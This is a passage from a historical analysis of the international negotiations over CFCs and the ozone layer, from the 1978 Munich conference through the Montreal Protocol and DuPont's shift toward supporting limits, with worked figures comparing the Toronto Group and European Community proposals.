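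Members also differed over how far to trust the models, with views in the 1980 report ranging from a high level of confidence to "strong reservations". The report predicted that this element of personal judgement would persist. The models it described predicted the largest losses at high latitudes in late winter and early spring, but they predicted slightly more loss in the northern hemisphere than in the southern and did not predict a hole over Antarctica.

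Policy was more sensitive. When UNEP's representative asked the committee in 1980 how governments could best carry out a recommendation to reduce CFC use, the Community's representative suggested confining the discussion to science. The committee could tell governments what CFCs might do to the ozone layer, but governments had to decide elsewhere how much risk to accept and who should pay to reduce it.

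### Appeals without binding force, 1978–1980

West Germany invited 13 other governments to a conference in Munich in December 1978. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1979)242* (1979), the conference's main recommendation, adopted unanimously, called for a "significant reduction" in CFC releases over the next few years, compared with 1975, but gave no figure or deadline. It also said that decisive cuts would be necessary "in the light of new and convincing scientific evidence". A government could take this to mean that such evidence already existed or that it could wait for the evidence before acting.

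The Munich appeal still helped produce a binding, though undemanding, rule. Less than two weeks later, the German delegation asked the Community's environment ministers to consider cutting aerosol use by 30% from its 1975 level by January 1981. The Commission then drafted the measure that ministers eventually adopted, which used 1976 as the baseline and set a deadline almost a year later than the Germans had proposed.

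Governments met again in Oslo in April 1980, where the United States announced its plan to freeze production. According to Blum, who represented the Environmental Protection Agency, the other countries called lower emissions "a desirable objective" and agreed to pursue comparable goals by whatever means they had. This wording did not commit them to a freeze, though Canada promised to consider a similar step.

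Two weeks after Oslo, UNEP's Governing Council recommended that all governments significantly reduce their use of CFC-11 and CFC-12, especially where use was high, and not increase production capacity (text reproduced in UNEP, 1981). The Council thus endorsed both the American and the European approach, but set no numbers for either. When the two sides later argued over which approach to put in a treaty, each could cite the Council's support.

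### Negotiations from the 1981 mandate

On 26 May 1981 the Governing Council decided to begin work on a global framework convention, a treaty of general duties that later protocols could turn into binding limits. It set up a working group of legal and technical experts and asked the Coordinating Committee to supply the science.

UNEP's staff gave the group two reasons for a worldwide treaty. First, countries other than the United States and the Community's members had increased their use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by 36% between 1976 and 1979, which offset much of the fall in American and European sprays. Second, delay would lead to greater ozone loss. In some of the staff's scenarios, ozone loss kept growing after governments began steady cuts in 2000, and reached about 1.7 times its level in that year before recovery began.

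The group met seven times between January 1982 and January 1985. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) lists experts and observers from 50 countries, but only about a third of the countries attended all four formal sessions, most of which had two parts. European associations of chemical and aerosol companies sent observers to some of the meetings.

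Finland, Norway and Sweden submitted the first draft convention in 1982. For the meeting of October 1983 they also submitted a draft annex of measures to "control, limit and reduce" the use and emissions of fully halogenated CFCs. By 1984 the group was working on a draft protocol with almost the same title as the annex. Putting limits in a separate protocol let governments finish the convention without agreeing on them, but it also made them easier to leave out.

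The Nordic countries, Canada and the United States belonged to what became known as the Toronto Group, which wanted international cuts in aerosol use. In January 1985 Canada presented a proposal on behalf of six governments. Each country would choose one of four obligations:

1. Cut CFC use in aerosols by 80% within four years, and apply the same limit to use and exports together within six.
2. Ban all but essential uses in aerosols within four years, and all but essential exports within six.
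3. Cut CFC use in aerosols by 70% within four years, include exports within six, and freeze production capacity.
4. Cut total CFC use, in all products, by 20% within four years.

Except for the ban, countries would measure their cuts from their year of highest use. This favoured countries that had acted early, because their earlier reductions would count. The Montreal Protocol later measured cuts from 1986, so reductions made before then did not count.

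The Community proposed applying its own two rules to every country. Within two years of joining, countries would use 30% less CFC-11 and CFC-12 in aerosols than in 1976. They would also not increase their capacity to make these gases. Developing countries would be exempt for uses they considered vital.

| | Toronto Group | European Community |
|---|---|---|
| Already done at home | Several members had banned most CFC sprays | 30% less CFC in sprays than in 1976; no new capacity |
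| Proposed for everyone | A choice of four limits, three of them mainly on sprays | 30% less CFC in sprays; no new capacity |
| Further effort by its sponsors | Little for countries with a ban | Little until factories filled their idle capacity |
| Cost to the other side | Under the three spray options, removing at least half of the CFCs left in Community sprays | A ceiling on later growth, including in foam and cooling |
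| Main gap | Two options let other uses grow without limit | Community output could still rise by more than half |

Aerosol sprays in the European Community still used about 115,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1981. If their use had peaked in 1976, the 70% cut would have allowed 53,000 tonnes and the 80% cut 35,000.

The Community objected that the four options still amounted to an aerosol ban, but the fourth only limited total use and let each country decide where to make the cut. The Community might also have been able to meet that limit. In 1979 its use of CFC-11 and CFC-12, excluding exports, was already 10% below the 1976 level. The cut in aerosols by 1981 would have achieved nearly all of the remaining 10% if other uses had not grown. They were growing, however, so the Community would have had to keep making cuts to stay under the limit.

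The third option was also close to the Community's own plan, since both combined an aerosol cut with a capacity freeze. It differed mainly in requiring a cut of 70% instead of 30%. A compromise between the two would have been easy to write, but it would still have forced European companies to give up more of their largest market and American companies to accept a capacity limit that their government had not imposed.

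### Why each proposal looked inadequate to the other side

By 1985 the latest sales figures supported both sides' arguments. Tolba (1985), in *Facing a Distant Threat*, his opening speech to the Vienna conference as head of UNEP, reported that aerosol use had fallen by 51% between 1976 and 1983, which the Toronto Group could cite as evidence that aerosol cuts worked. But other uses had risen by 36%, and total production had grown by about 7% in the last year, so the Community could argue that aerosol cuts alone were not enough.

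The American expert argued that a capacity cap would do nothing until demand had used up factories' idle capacity, by which time irreparable damage might have occurred. Governments would then have to restrict important uses with few substitutes, having missed the chance to remove CFCs from sprays cheaply. A cap would also freeze existing market shares. Canada added that a cap could raise CFC prices and so transfer money from developing countries to producers in rich ones.

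The Community replied that a ban would delay the problem by only a few years. In a February 1985 paper, the European Commission called the Toronto proposal a "multi-option to disaster". It calculated that if non-aerosol uses grew by 3% a year while aerosol use stayed at the 1983 level, production by the reporting companies would reach 1.8 million tonnes before 2030, nearly three times its 1983 level. It also argued that after 50 years it would matter little whether countries had reduced aerosol use, frozen it or let it return to the 1976 level.

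That is roughly true of annual production but not of the amount in the atmosphere. Reported aerosol use in 1983 was 220,000 tonnes below the 1976 level. Keeping it at the 1983 level for 50 years would prevent the use of 11 million tonnes of CFCs, about 17 times all reported production in 1983. Because CFCs are long-lived, much of that gas would otherwise still be in the air at the end of that period.

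A rough comparison using the Commission's figures shows what each side was offering. In 1983 aerosols used 212,000 tonnes and everything else 433,000. The Commission suggested that the reporting companies could safely make up to 1 million tonnes a year. Suppose every country cut aerosol use to 20% of its 1976 level, or about 86,000 tonnes in total, and other uses grew by 3% a year. Production after t years, in thousands of tonnes, would be

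86 + 433 × 1.03^t,

which reaches 1,000 after about 25 years, or around 2008. With aerosol use unchanged, production would reach the cap around 2003 and then stop growing. The aerosol cut would therefore keep annual production lower until about 2008, and total production since 1983 lower until about 2020. After that the cap would do better. A treaty that applied both measures would have done better than either.

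Both sides also cited a November 1984 paper in *Nature*, in which three American scientists warned that ozone loss might accelerate sharply once chlorine in the stratosphere passed a critical level. The United States saw this "chlorine catastrophe" as a reason to cut emissions at once, while the Community thought it was a reason to cap production permanently, because an aerosol ban would not stop chlorine from eventually reaching that level. Better agreement on the chemistry would not have ended this dispute, because both sides were worried about the same danger but disagreed about how to respond.

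The chemical industry favoured the Community's reading. The European manufacturers' federation presented model calculations by Guy Brasseur and Anne de Rudder of a Belgian research institute, and concluded from them that the threat was distant and that a ban would achieve little more than a cap. Canada's evidence was also open to question. Its expert, speaking for the six governments, said that a 2.5% loss of ozone could add 5 million skin cancer cases a year. The American task force's median estimate of 1975 implied only about 15,000 extra cases a year in the United States for the same loss. The Canadian figure makes sense only if it was a total over many years.

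The working group could not choose between the proposals, so it sent both to the diplomatic conference in Vienna as alternatives. Apart from the sponsors, three experts preferred the Toronto text, one preferred the Community's, and four wanted to send both. Another expert warned that the biggest producers had to agree and that smaller ones "should not try to impose their views".

Neither text put any pressure on countries that stayed out. The draft protocol would have taken effect with as few as nine ratifications. It did not restrict trade with non-parties, so a country could have refused to join and kept selling CFCs to countries that had joined.

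### What the Vienna Convention required

The conference met in Vienna from 18 to 22 March 1985. Tolba told delegates that earlier environmental treaties had responded to visible damage, such as polluted coasts or disappearing species, while this one dealt with a threat that was still distant. He asked governments to adopt both the convention and protocols with real limits.

The convention has 21 articles and two annexes, one on research and one on information exchange. According to DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, governments' main duties were to take "appropriate" measures to protect the ozone layer, cooperate in research and share information. They could also adopt protocols with more specific obligations.

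The convention did not define which measures were appropriate. It set no limits on CFC production or use, no dates for reductions and no trade restrictions. A country could join without changing its CFC industry, which helps explain why governments that disagreed so strongly over aerosols could sign the same treaty. The Community signed on the last day of the conference.

Governments continued to pursue a protocol. The conference agreed to keep working on concrete measures, and UNEP later organised a workshop for 1986 to compare the options. According to UNEP, a steering committee then scheduled new negotiations for November 1986 and February 1987, followed by a diplomatic conference in April 1987. The diplomatic conference did not meet until September 1987.

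### Whether the talks were wasted

DeSombre argues that starting with a convention produced a stronger agreement sooner than waiting until governments were ready to accept serious cuts would have. This is plausible, but the convention alone is weak evidence for it. UNEP already had a working group and a draft protocol, and could have continued the talks without a treaty that required so little.

The committee's work and the drafting were more useful. By 1985 governments and manufacturers had a common set of production figures, an agreed account of how CFCs destroy ozone, and a much narrower range of estimates for the extra ultraviolet radiation. The draft protocol already provided for annual reports, regular reviews of the limits in light of new evidence, and special treatment for developing countries. The Montreal Protocol has versions of all three. Negotiators who met in 1986 could concentrate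 on which chemicals to limit and by how much.

This preparation took time, and reported production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 rose by 16% between 1982 and 1984, while the working group was meeting. The talks also hardened the difference between the domestic policies of the Toronto Group and the European Community. Each side had a measure that its own companies had already absorbed, and wanted a treaty that would require more of its competitors than of itself. The aerosol bans gave the Toronto Group a tested proposal, but the group could not make the Community accept it.

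Even so, the failure to agree on a protocol in 1985 probably did little lasting harm. The Toronto proposal would have required no cuts until two years after a country joined, and most of its limits would have taken four to six years. The Montreal Protocol covered every use of the main CFCs, and reported aerosol use fell to about 49,000 tonnes by 1990, well below the 86,000 tonnes that an 80% cut from the 1976 level would have allowed. An aerosol treaty in 1985 might also have persuaded some governments that they had dealt with the problem, though its review clause would have let them tighten the limits.

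Negotiators could not have counted on this outcome, and the convention did not require any government to cut its emissions if the reassuring ozone forecast of October 1984 proved wrong.

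## The ozone hole and the negotiation of the Montreal Protocol, 1985–1987

In September 1987, thirty months after the Vienna conference ended without agreement on limits, governments signed a protocol that would eventually halve CFC use in industrial countries. Alarm over a hole in the Antarctic ozone layer, a lawsuit in Washington and a change in what negotiators were trying to limit all helped to end the deadlock.

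### What the British scientists found

British scientists had measured ozone above Halley, a research station in Antarctica, since 1957. Their reading for October, early spring there, fell from about 300 Dobson units in 1975 to below 200 in 1984. A hundred Dobson units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at sea-level pressure. According to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, the layer was by then about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the scientists, at first thought the loss might be limited to Antarctica and of purely scientific interest.

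In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin published *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. They pointed out that the reassuring forecasts of the time came from one-dimensional models for a latitude of 30° north, though people often took these forecasts as estimates for the whole globe. Air movements in the lower Antarctic stratosphere had apparently not changed, so the researchers looked for a chemical cause of the ozone losses. They suggested that extreme cold, together with the unusual sunlight near the pole, made the region especially sensitive to rising chlorine.

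Firm evidence that chlorine caused the ozone hole came only after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. In a May 1987 briefing, White House staff described a spring ozone loss of 40% to 50%, roughly offset by a build-up of ozone in a ring around the hole. They called the observations consistent with man-made chlorine being the cause, but "not proof" of it (Reagan Library, *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone*, 1987).

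Measurements elsewhere were no clearer. Dozens of ground stations showed no trend since 1960, while satellites and a smaller group of stations showed a decline, mostly since 1981. The staff could not tell whether the decline came from CFCs, a volcanic eruption, a change in the sun's output or a drifting satellite sensor. Interpretations ranged from no human effect to a decline two or three times as large as theory predicted.

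Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole a political trigger, even if it was not a scientific one, and that seems right. A "hole" held public attention as a gradual decline had not, and in spring 1986 environmental groups called for immediate cuts. The discovery also weakened the case for waiting until the models improved, since the models had not predicted a loss of a third of the ozone. But some of what followed was already under way before the discovery. Delegates at the Vienna conference had decided to keep working on limits, and the NRDC, the environmental group that had petitioned against CFC sprays in 1974, had gone to court.

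### A court deadline in Washington

The NRDC built its case on the EPA's abandoned proposal of 1980. The Clean Air Act required the agency to regulate any substance it judged likely to affect the stratosphere, if the effects could reasonably be expected to endanger health. In its 1980 notice, the EPA had called CFC emissions a significant and increasing threat. The NRDC argued that this judgment obliged the agency to regulate. It sued in late November. The year was evidently 1984, because the court let the industry's alliance join the case on 1 March 1985.

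The NRDC and the EPA agreed on terms in December 1985, and a judge approved them the following May. By 1 May 1987, the EPA had to propose new controls or explain why it proposed none, and it had to make a final decision by 1 November. The court later moved these dates to 1 December 1987 and 1 August 1988.

The order set a deadline for the EPA's decision without specifying the outcome, but legal risk limited the agency's choices in practice. In *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions*, Colson (1987) advised his State Department colleagues that a decision not to act would probably not survive a legal challenge because of what officials had already said on the record about the risk.

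So without a treaty, the United States would probably set new limits that foreign competitors did not face. White House staff wanted to avoid this, partly to protect American companies and partly because the United States now accounted for only 27% of world CFC use. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion* reports that EPA administrator Lee Thomas told a House subcommittee he opposed acting alone, but promised a decision by May. NRDC lawyer David Doniger recalls in the group's *Clean Air Warrior* that the settlement gave "important leverage both here and abroad". He has an interest in saying so, but the White House papers support his claim, at least about leverage within the United States.

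Bills in Congress added to the pressure. They would have cut American CFC use without waiting for other countries and restricted imports from countries that did not make similar cuts. European and Japanese exporters could therefore lose sales in the United States even if the treaty talks failed. None of the bills had become law by September 1987, and it is hard to tell how much they influenced foreign governments.

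### The workshops of 1986

UNEP held two workshops in 1986 to compare ways of limiting CFCs. The first, in Rome in May, made little progress. UNEP's *Report of the First Part of the Workshop* (1986) records that more than 170 requests for data had produced only 18 replies. Experts disagreed about how fast CFC use would grow. One proposed testing rates of 1.2%, 2.5% and 3.8% a year, but British and industry representatives thought such long forecasts were little better than guesses. The group eventually accepted any rate from 0% to 5%. At 5% a year, production would grow more than elevenfold over fifty years.

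The second workshop, at Leesburg in Virginia that September, was more useful. Richard Benedick, the American diplomat who chaired it, said that its purpose was to exchange views and not to negotiate. UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986) summarises several papers that bore directly on the old quarrel between an aerosol ban and a capacity cap:

- Irving Mintzer of the World Resources Institute modelled caps on production and capacity, and separate limits on aerosols and foam. Neither approach, as he modelled it, adequately limited the build-up of chlorine.
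- Guy Brasseur calculated that adding an aerosol ban to a capacity cap would reduce the ozone loss expected in 2100 from 4% to 3%.
- John Hoffman of the EPA argued that keeping the loss at 50° north to 1% or 2% would require emissions below their 1980 level.

The first two results suggested that each side's preferred measure did some good but that neither was enough. Hoffman's result meant that governments would have to cut total emissions, and a cap set well above current output could not achieve that.

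Discussion turned to the advantages of limiting CFC use as a whole. A representative of Europe's aerosol companies said that controls on a single source would be less effective in the long run than overall controls. His members stood to gain from that argument, but several other experts also favoured an overall limit. Their reason was much the same as the EPA's in 1980: the market would direct the remaining CFCs to the most valued uses. In the same month as this discussion, American CFC companies dropped their opposition to international limits.

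### How the consumption formula worked

Negotiators still had to decide what to count. The formula they adopted defines a country's consumption as

consumption = production + imports − exports.

Suppose country A makes 120 tonnes of CFCs, imports 5 and exports 25, while country B makes 70, imports 30 and exports none. Both consume 100 tonnes. A has already banned CFC sprays and B has not:

| Tonnes | Country A | Country B |
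|---|---:|---:|
| Sprays | 5 | 55 |
| Refrigeration | 45 | 20 |
| Foam and solvents | 50 | 25 |
| Total consumption | 100 | 100 |
| Cut required by a complete spray ban | 5 | 55 |
| Cut required by a 50% limit on consumption | 50 | 50 |

Under a spray ban, B makes nearly all the cuts. Under the consumption limit, B can cut 50 tonnes from sprays and nothing from refrigeration or foam, while A might cut 35 tonnes from foam and solvents and 15 from refrigeration. The two governments no longer have to agree on which uses are essential. Growth in other uses also can't cancel the cut, as it did after the aerosol bans, because if B's foam makers use another 10 tonnes, other users in B have to use 10 tonnes less.

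Because imports count towards consumption, B also cannot lower its consumption by shutting its factories and importing the same amount. A gains nothing under this limit by exporting less, because those 25 tonnes of exports count towards the buyer's consumption. A limit on production alone would have left importing countries dependent on whatever the producing countries chose to sell them.

The formula settled the argument over sprays, but it did not make the burden equal. The United States had already made its easiest cut, and White House staff knew that it would receive no credit for it under the baseline. Sprays now accounted for only 3% of American use, weighted by the damage each gas did to ozone. Some people wanted equal percentage cuts to begin only after every country had eliminated nonessential aerosols, but others thought that countries still using CFC sprays freely would never agree.

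The disadvantage was smaller than it looked, because the United States could still make cheap cuts. The EPA found in a preliminary analysis that the country could quickly eliminate 30% of its weighted use for less than 15 cents a kilogram.

### The international bargaining

The American government set its aims on 28 November 1986, shortly before formal talks resumed in Geneva. It wanted an early freeze on emissions of the most damaging CFCs and halons, the bromine-based gases in some fire extinguishers. Reductions of up to 95% would follow, subject to regular scientific reviews.

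At the next round, in Vienna in February 1987, Austrian chairman Winfried Lang envisaged a freeze at 1986 levels and a 20% cut within three years. Benedick called 20% "totally unacceptable" and said that an immediate cut of 85% was needed just to keep the amount of CFCs in the atmosphere steady. He also accused some participants of putting short-term profits first. A *New York Times* report on the meeting, in the Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone V (1 of 12)* (1987), shows that the European Community was divided. West Germany was willing to seek a 50% cut, and its closest allies were the Netherlands and Denmark, while Britain was at the other extreme. The Community could not negotiate officially until its members agreed.

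At the end of April, a small group of delegation heads in Geneva drafted a text that narrowed the gap. It proposed a freeze within two years of the treaty taking effect, an automatic 20% cut after four years, and a possible further cut of 30%. The text offered two versions of the last step, either a cut after six years if a majority voted for it or a cut after eight years unless two-thirds voted to stop it. The second version was slower but more likely to produce a cut, because opponents would have to win the vote.

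In *Ozone Protection Negotiations*, Negroponte (1987) told his State Department superiors that the Geneva round had brought agreement "within reach", and credited the leadership of Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP.

The Community, Japan and the Soviet Union had wanted to cover only CFC-11 and CFC-12, which would have left out CFC-113, a solvent whose use was growing fast. They had also opposed the second cut. According to the Domestic Policy Council's *Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations*, the Community and then Japan agreed to include CFC-113, and American officials expected the Soviet Union to accept the full list despite its questions about halons.

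The United States also protected an exception of its own, refusing to go beyond a freeze on halons because its armed forces used them. Fire extinguishing used only 6,250 tonnes of chemicals in the United States in 1985 but made up 20% of the country's weighted use.

The Community gave up the most in the final bargain. Its own rules would have let its factories use their idle capacity, about 35% of the total. A freeze at 1986 production prevented this, and a 50% cut would leave plants working at about a third of capacity if 1986 output was near the 1985 level. In return, the Community did not have to ban sprays, although cutting them was the obvious way to comply. The Protocol also let Community members meet the consumption limits jointly, so one country could use more if another used less.

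The Soviet Union won a narrower concession. A country could add to its 1986 baseline the output of factories already planned and under construction or contract, if it finished them by the end of 1990 and kept its consumption below half a kilogram per person.

### The dispute within the Reagan administration

While Benedick was pressing the Europeans for deeper cuts, Interior Secretary Donald Hodel was leading an effort in Washington to weaken his instructions. Hodel and his allies, who included officials from Commerce, Agriculture and the budget office, questioned the science and opposed the second cut. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), the State Department and the EPA thought that a treaty with only a 20% cut might be worse than no treaty, because it would falsely suggest that governments had done enough.

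Commerce officials cited the aerosol ban to argue against the United States taking the lead again. In March 1987 they wrote that American action in the 1970s had not reduced CFC emissions, and that they saw little prospect of persuading other countries to join a protocol now. The first claim was wrong, because the fall in American aerosol use had helped to bring world production down until 1982. They had better reason to doubt that enough countries would ratify. By December 1986, 28 countries had signed the Vienna Convention but only six to eight had ratified it.

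The president's Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical of regulation, weakened the opponents' economic case by using the EPA's risk assessment to put a value on the lives that controls would save. The assessment projected that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer among people then alive or born by 2075. A further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700. The freeze and 20% cut would prevent so many more deaths because the assessment compared them with a future in which CFC use kept growing.

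The economists estimated that the freeze and first cut would cost at most $13 billion and bring benefits about 100 times greater, which implies roughly $1.3 trillion in benefits. They put the benefit of the second cut at $106 billion.

The projection of almost a million deaths covers people who would die well into the twenty-second century. Spread over 180 years, it comes to about 5,500 deaths a year, compared with the 9,000 or so Americans who died of skin cancer each year in the mid-1980s. The EPA assumed that people would not change their behaviour and that medicine would not improve, so it may have overstated the deaths. But even if it had overstated them tenfold, the benefits of the first step would still have been ten times the costs. The calculation used models of gradual ozone loss, so it did not depend on what had caused the Antarctic hole.

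Hodel instead proposed what Doniger calls a "personal protection plan". The NRDC told reporters that this meant wearing hats and sunglasses instead of phasing out CFCs, and Doniger says the resulting story turned public opinion firmly against the chemicals. The president's economists had already seen that relying on protection was flawed, because people value going outside freely and having to cover up would itself be a harm caused by ozone loss.

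A cabinet-level meeting on 20 May failed to settle the dispute. Three weeks later, Benedick (1987) described "deep agency divisions" in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. Secretary of State George Shultz urged that the question go to the president. Reagan met the council on 18 June and wrote in his diary that day that he did not have the answers. Six days later he initialled every option that both the State Department and the EPA supported.

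Reagan's reasons for approving the instructions are not clear. Benedick credited Shultz's private interventions. The National Security Archive thinks the economic analysis must also have mattered, and adds that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened conservatives in the administration. The instructions did not depend on a settled view of the science. White House (1987) referred only to chemicals "believed capable of future depletion of stratospheric ozone".

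### What governments agreed in Montreal

The Protocol limited both production and consumption of five CFCs: CFC-11, CFC-12, CFC-113, CFC-114 and CFC-115. It weighted each gas by its estimated power to destroy ozone, so governments could choose between gases as well as between uses. The limits for industrial countries, as percentages of 1986 levels, were:

| Starting date | CFCs | Halons |
|---|---|---|
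| July 1989 | 100% | No limit |
| January 1992 | 100% | 100% |
| July 1993 | 80% | 100% |
| July 1998 | 50% | 100% |

The last CFC cut would take place automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of their combined consumption, voted against it. This largely followed the version of the April text that put the burden of winning a vote on opponents of the cut. Weighting votes by consumption also addressed an American concern that developing countries, once in the majority, could outvote the main users.

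Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs a head each year, about a third of the American level in 1985, could delay each step by ten years. Producers elsewhere could exceed their production limits by 10%, and later 15%, partly to supply these countries. American officials had wanted tight conditions because they calculated that concessions under discussion in the spring could double the world production ceiling if countries used them fully.

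The Protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if the Vienna Convention was in force and at least 11 countries representing two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986 had ratified the Protocol. Otherwise it would take effect once both conditions were met. The United States accounted for 27% of world use, so the other countries could reach two-thirds without it only if almost all of them joined. The Protocol also restricted trade with non-parties.

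Even full compliance would not have stopped CFCs from building up in the atmosphere. If an 85% cut was necessary to hold the amount steady, natural processes were removing only about 15% as much as people emitted each year, and the other 85% accumulated. After a 50% cut, emissions would still exceed removal by 35% of the old emissions level, so the build-up would continue at about two-fifths of its previous rate. Growth in developing countries would make it faster. Governments agreed to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with a new scientific assessment before each review.

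## Why DuPont stopped opposing controls, 1980–1988

In 1980 DuPont helped to organise a campaign against new limits on CFCs. In September 1986 it called for worldwide limits, and in March 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. The dates do not fit well with a common explanation, that the company had found substitutes in the meantime. *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*, for example, lists "the availability of acceptable substitutes" among the sources of the Montreal Protocol. But DuPont already knew of leading candidates in 1980, when it was fighting limits, and it still had no new refrigerant to sell in 1986, when it called for limits.

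### Molecules, products and customers

A "substitute" can mean a molecule that chemists have identified, a product that a factory can deliver, or a product that customers will pay for. For DuPont, the molecules came first. According to Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement for Freon in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. HFCs, or hydrofluorocarbons, contain no chlorine, so they do not destroy ozone as CFCs do. In 1980 DuPont also published findings that several compounds could replace CFCs in some but not all uses. Companies had made one of these compounds, HCFC-22, since 1936, according to *Refrigerant Safety*.

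Turning HFC-134a into a product took about another decade. Companies had to test whether it was toxic, build expensive plants and wait for manufacturers to redesign their equipment. Thirteen CFC producers began pooling their safety tests only in late 1987 and early 1988 (Falkner 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*). GAO's *Stratospheric Ozone* reports that tests of the leading candidates were still going on in November 1988.

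Substitutes were easier to find for some uses, and by March 1988 DuPont had introduced new gases for blowing foam food packaging and new solvents for cleaning circuits. But forecasts that year put commercial production of the refrigerant HFC-134a no earlier than 1993. In 1989 DuPont announced that it would start by the end of 1990. It introduced its first HFC refrigerants under the Suva name in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants*. No car air conditioner contained HFC-134a in 1990, but by 2004 all new vehicles in North America, Japan and Europe used it, according to ICCT (2011).

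The remaining problem was finding customers for the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe report that producers expected them to cost five to ten times as much as CFC-11 and CFC-12. Few buyers had reason to pay that while CFCs were freely available. The Montreal Protocol was likely to change this by limiting the supply of CFCs, and from 1990 the United States also taxed them. DeSombre says the tax on CFC-11 rose from $1.37 a pound to $5.35 by 1995, and that the tax tripled the price of many ozone-depleting chemicals. Tripling the price would not by itself close a gap of five to ten times, but the limits on supply also raised CFC prices.

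| | 1980 | September 1986 | March 1988 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | Leading candidates known | Earlier work reviewed | Joint safety tests under way | First HFCs in commercial use |
| Products on sale | Other propellants; HCFC-22 for some cooling | Much the same | Also some foam gases and circuit cleaners | Also HFC refrigerants |
| Rules creating demand | Mainly aerosol limits | Mainly aerosol limits; treaty talks about to resume | Montreal Protocol signed but not in force | Protocol in force and tightened; US tax |
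| DuPont's position | Against further limits | For worldwide limits | For a phase-out | For a faster American phase-out |

The first two rows of the table hardly changed between 1980 and 1986, but DuPont's position did. The company's technical knowledge made this shift possible, but something else must explain its timing.

### The Alliance and the end of research

In 1980 DuPont, other producers and their customers formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to fight the EPA's proposed freeze. In Maxwell and Briscoe's view, the industry hardly needed a lobby once that proposal had lapsed.

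DuPont also stopped paying for research on substitutes. Falkner puts its spending in the second half of the 1970s at $70 million, though other figures are far lower. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, explained that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Greenpeace, in *Du Pont*, says that the company stopped because Reagan's election had removed the political pressure. Both explanations could be true, because customers were unlikely to accept the higher price unless governments restricted CFCs.

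DeSombre concludes that the producers really did stop researching alternatives, and that DuPont was not continuing in secret while telling regulators that nothing was available. In 1986 the Alliance was still saying that "fully satisfactory fluorocarbon alternatives will not become available in the foreseeable future". DuPont restarted its research that year, after governments had signed the Vienna Convention and gone back to discussing limits.

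### The commercial case for limits

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that CFCs had become a poor business and that DuPont saw substitutes as a better one. The collapse of the American aerosol market left producers with more factory capacity than they needed. For more than a decade, they could not raise prices faster than inflation, and DuPont had to give large customers substantial discounts. It cut its manufacturing costs, but not enough to restore profits. European companies kept selling CFCs for sprays, and by one estimate American manufacturers lost 20% of the world market because of the American ban.

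That estimate is plausible as a measure of lost demand, since American sprays still used about 136,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1977, roughly a fifth of reported world production. But the estimate does not show that European producers took DuPont's customers. The flat real prices are also weak evidence, because a price that only keeps up with inflation can still be profitable if costs rise no faster. The discounts and idle factories are more convincing, though rising sales for foam, cooling and cleaning had probably brought some of that capacity back into use by 1986.

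DuPont could expect higher margins on substitutes. Many companies could make CFCs, but the new chemicals needed complicated processes and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so DuPont would have fewer competitors. Most buyers could also afford the substitutes. Suppose a $500 refrigerator contains $1 worth of CFC. A refrigerant that costs ten times as much adds $9, less than 2% of the price. Refrigerator makers worried more about having to change their equipment too quickly.

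However, a single producer could not create this market by giving up CFCs, because its customers would buy them from other producers. Limits in one country would not be enough either if foreign producers could keep expanding. This may explain why DuPont resisted the EPA's freeze in 1980, even though higher CFC prices could have brought producers up to $4 billion if they had received the permits free.

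There is less direct evidence that profit was the deciding factor in DuPont's change of position in 1986. The head of its Freon division spoke openly of "a billion-pound market", but that was in 1988, after the company had changed its position and governments had signed the protocol.

### What DuPont decided in 1986

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the ozone forecasts in light of rising CFC production. They used models and assumptions similar to those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report. Almost every scenario they tested led to significant ozone loss. They concluded that production should not rise above its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

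Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, also believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted first. They had good reason to believe this, because the NRDC had won a court deadline. An international limit would at least apply to DuPont's competitors too.

Falkner writes that DuPont "single-handedly" broke the industry's united opposition. Maxwell and Briscoe describe a more cautious DuPont, which worked to win over the CFC users in the Alliance and waited for the Alliance to announce support for limits before announcing its own. Both announcements came in September 1986.

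In a statement circulated with a letter dated 26 September, DuPont said that world CFC production had returned to its mid-1970s level. Current emissions posed no immediate danger, but the models predicted significant ozone loss if emissions grew to three to five times that level. Scientists could not say how much growth was safe and might need decades to find out. DuPont therefore thought it "prudent to limit worldwide emissions". It also mentioned concern that CFCs were warming the climate.

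This explanation deserves some weight because the reassuring forecasts had assumed constant emissions, and emissions were now growing. DuPont could change its mind for that reason without accepting that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

But DuPont also made a commercial argument in the same statement. It complained that neither the market nor regulators had given companies enough incentive to commercialise substitutes. With the right incentives, it said, companies could introduce alternatives in volume in roughly five years. DuPont wanted countries to act together partly because controls raised questions of trade and fairness.

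Maxwell and Briscoe think the five-year estimate greatly strengthened the case for a phase-out. Regulators who wanted one could now point out that the industry thought substitutes were feasible. DuPont did not yet want a phase-out. It preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years over the EPA's ten, and its support for the protocol depended on assurances that no provision would favour European producers.

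### Why European producers were suspicious

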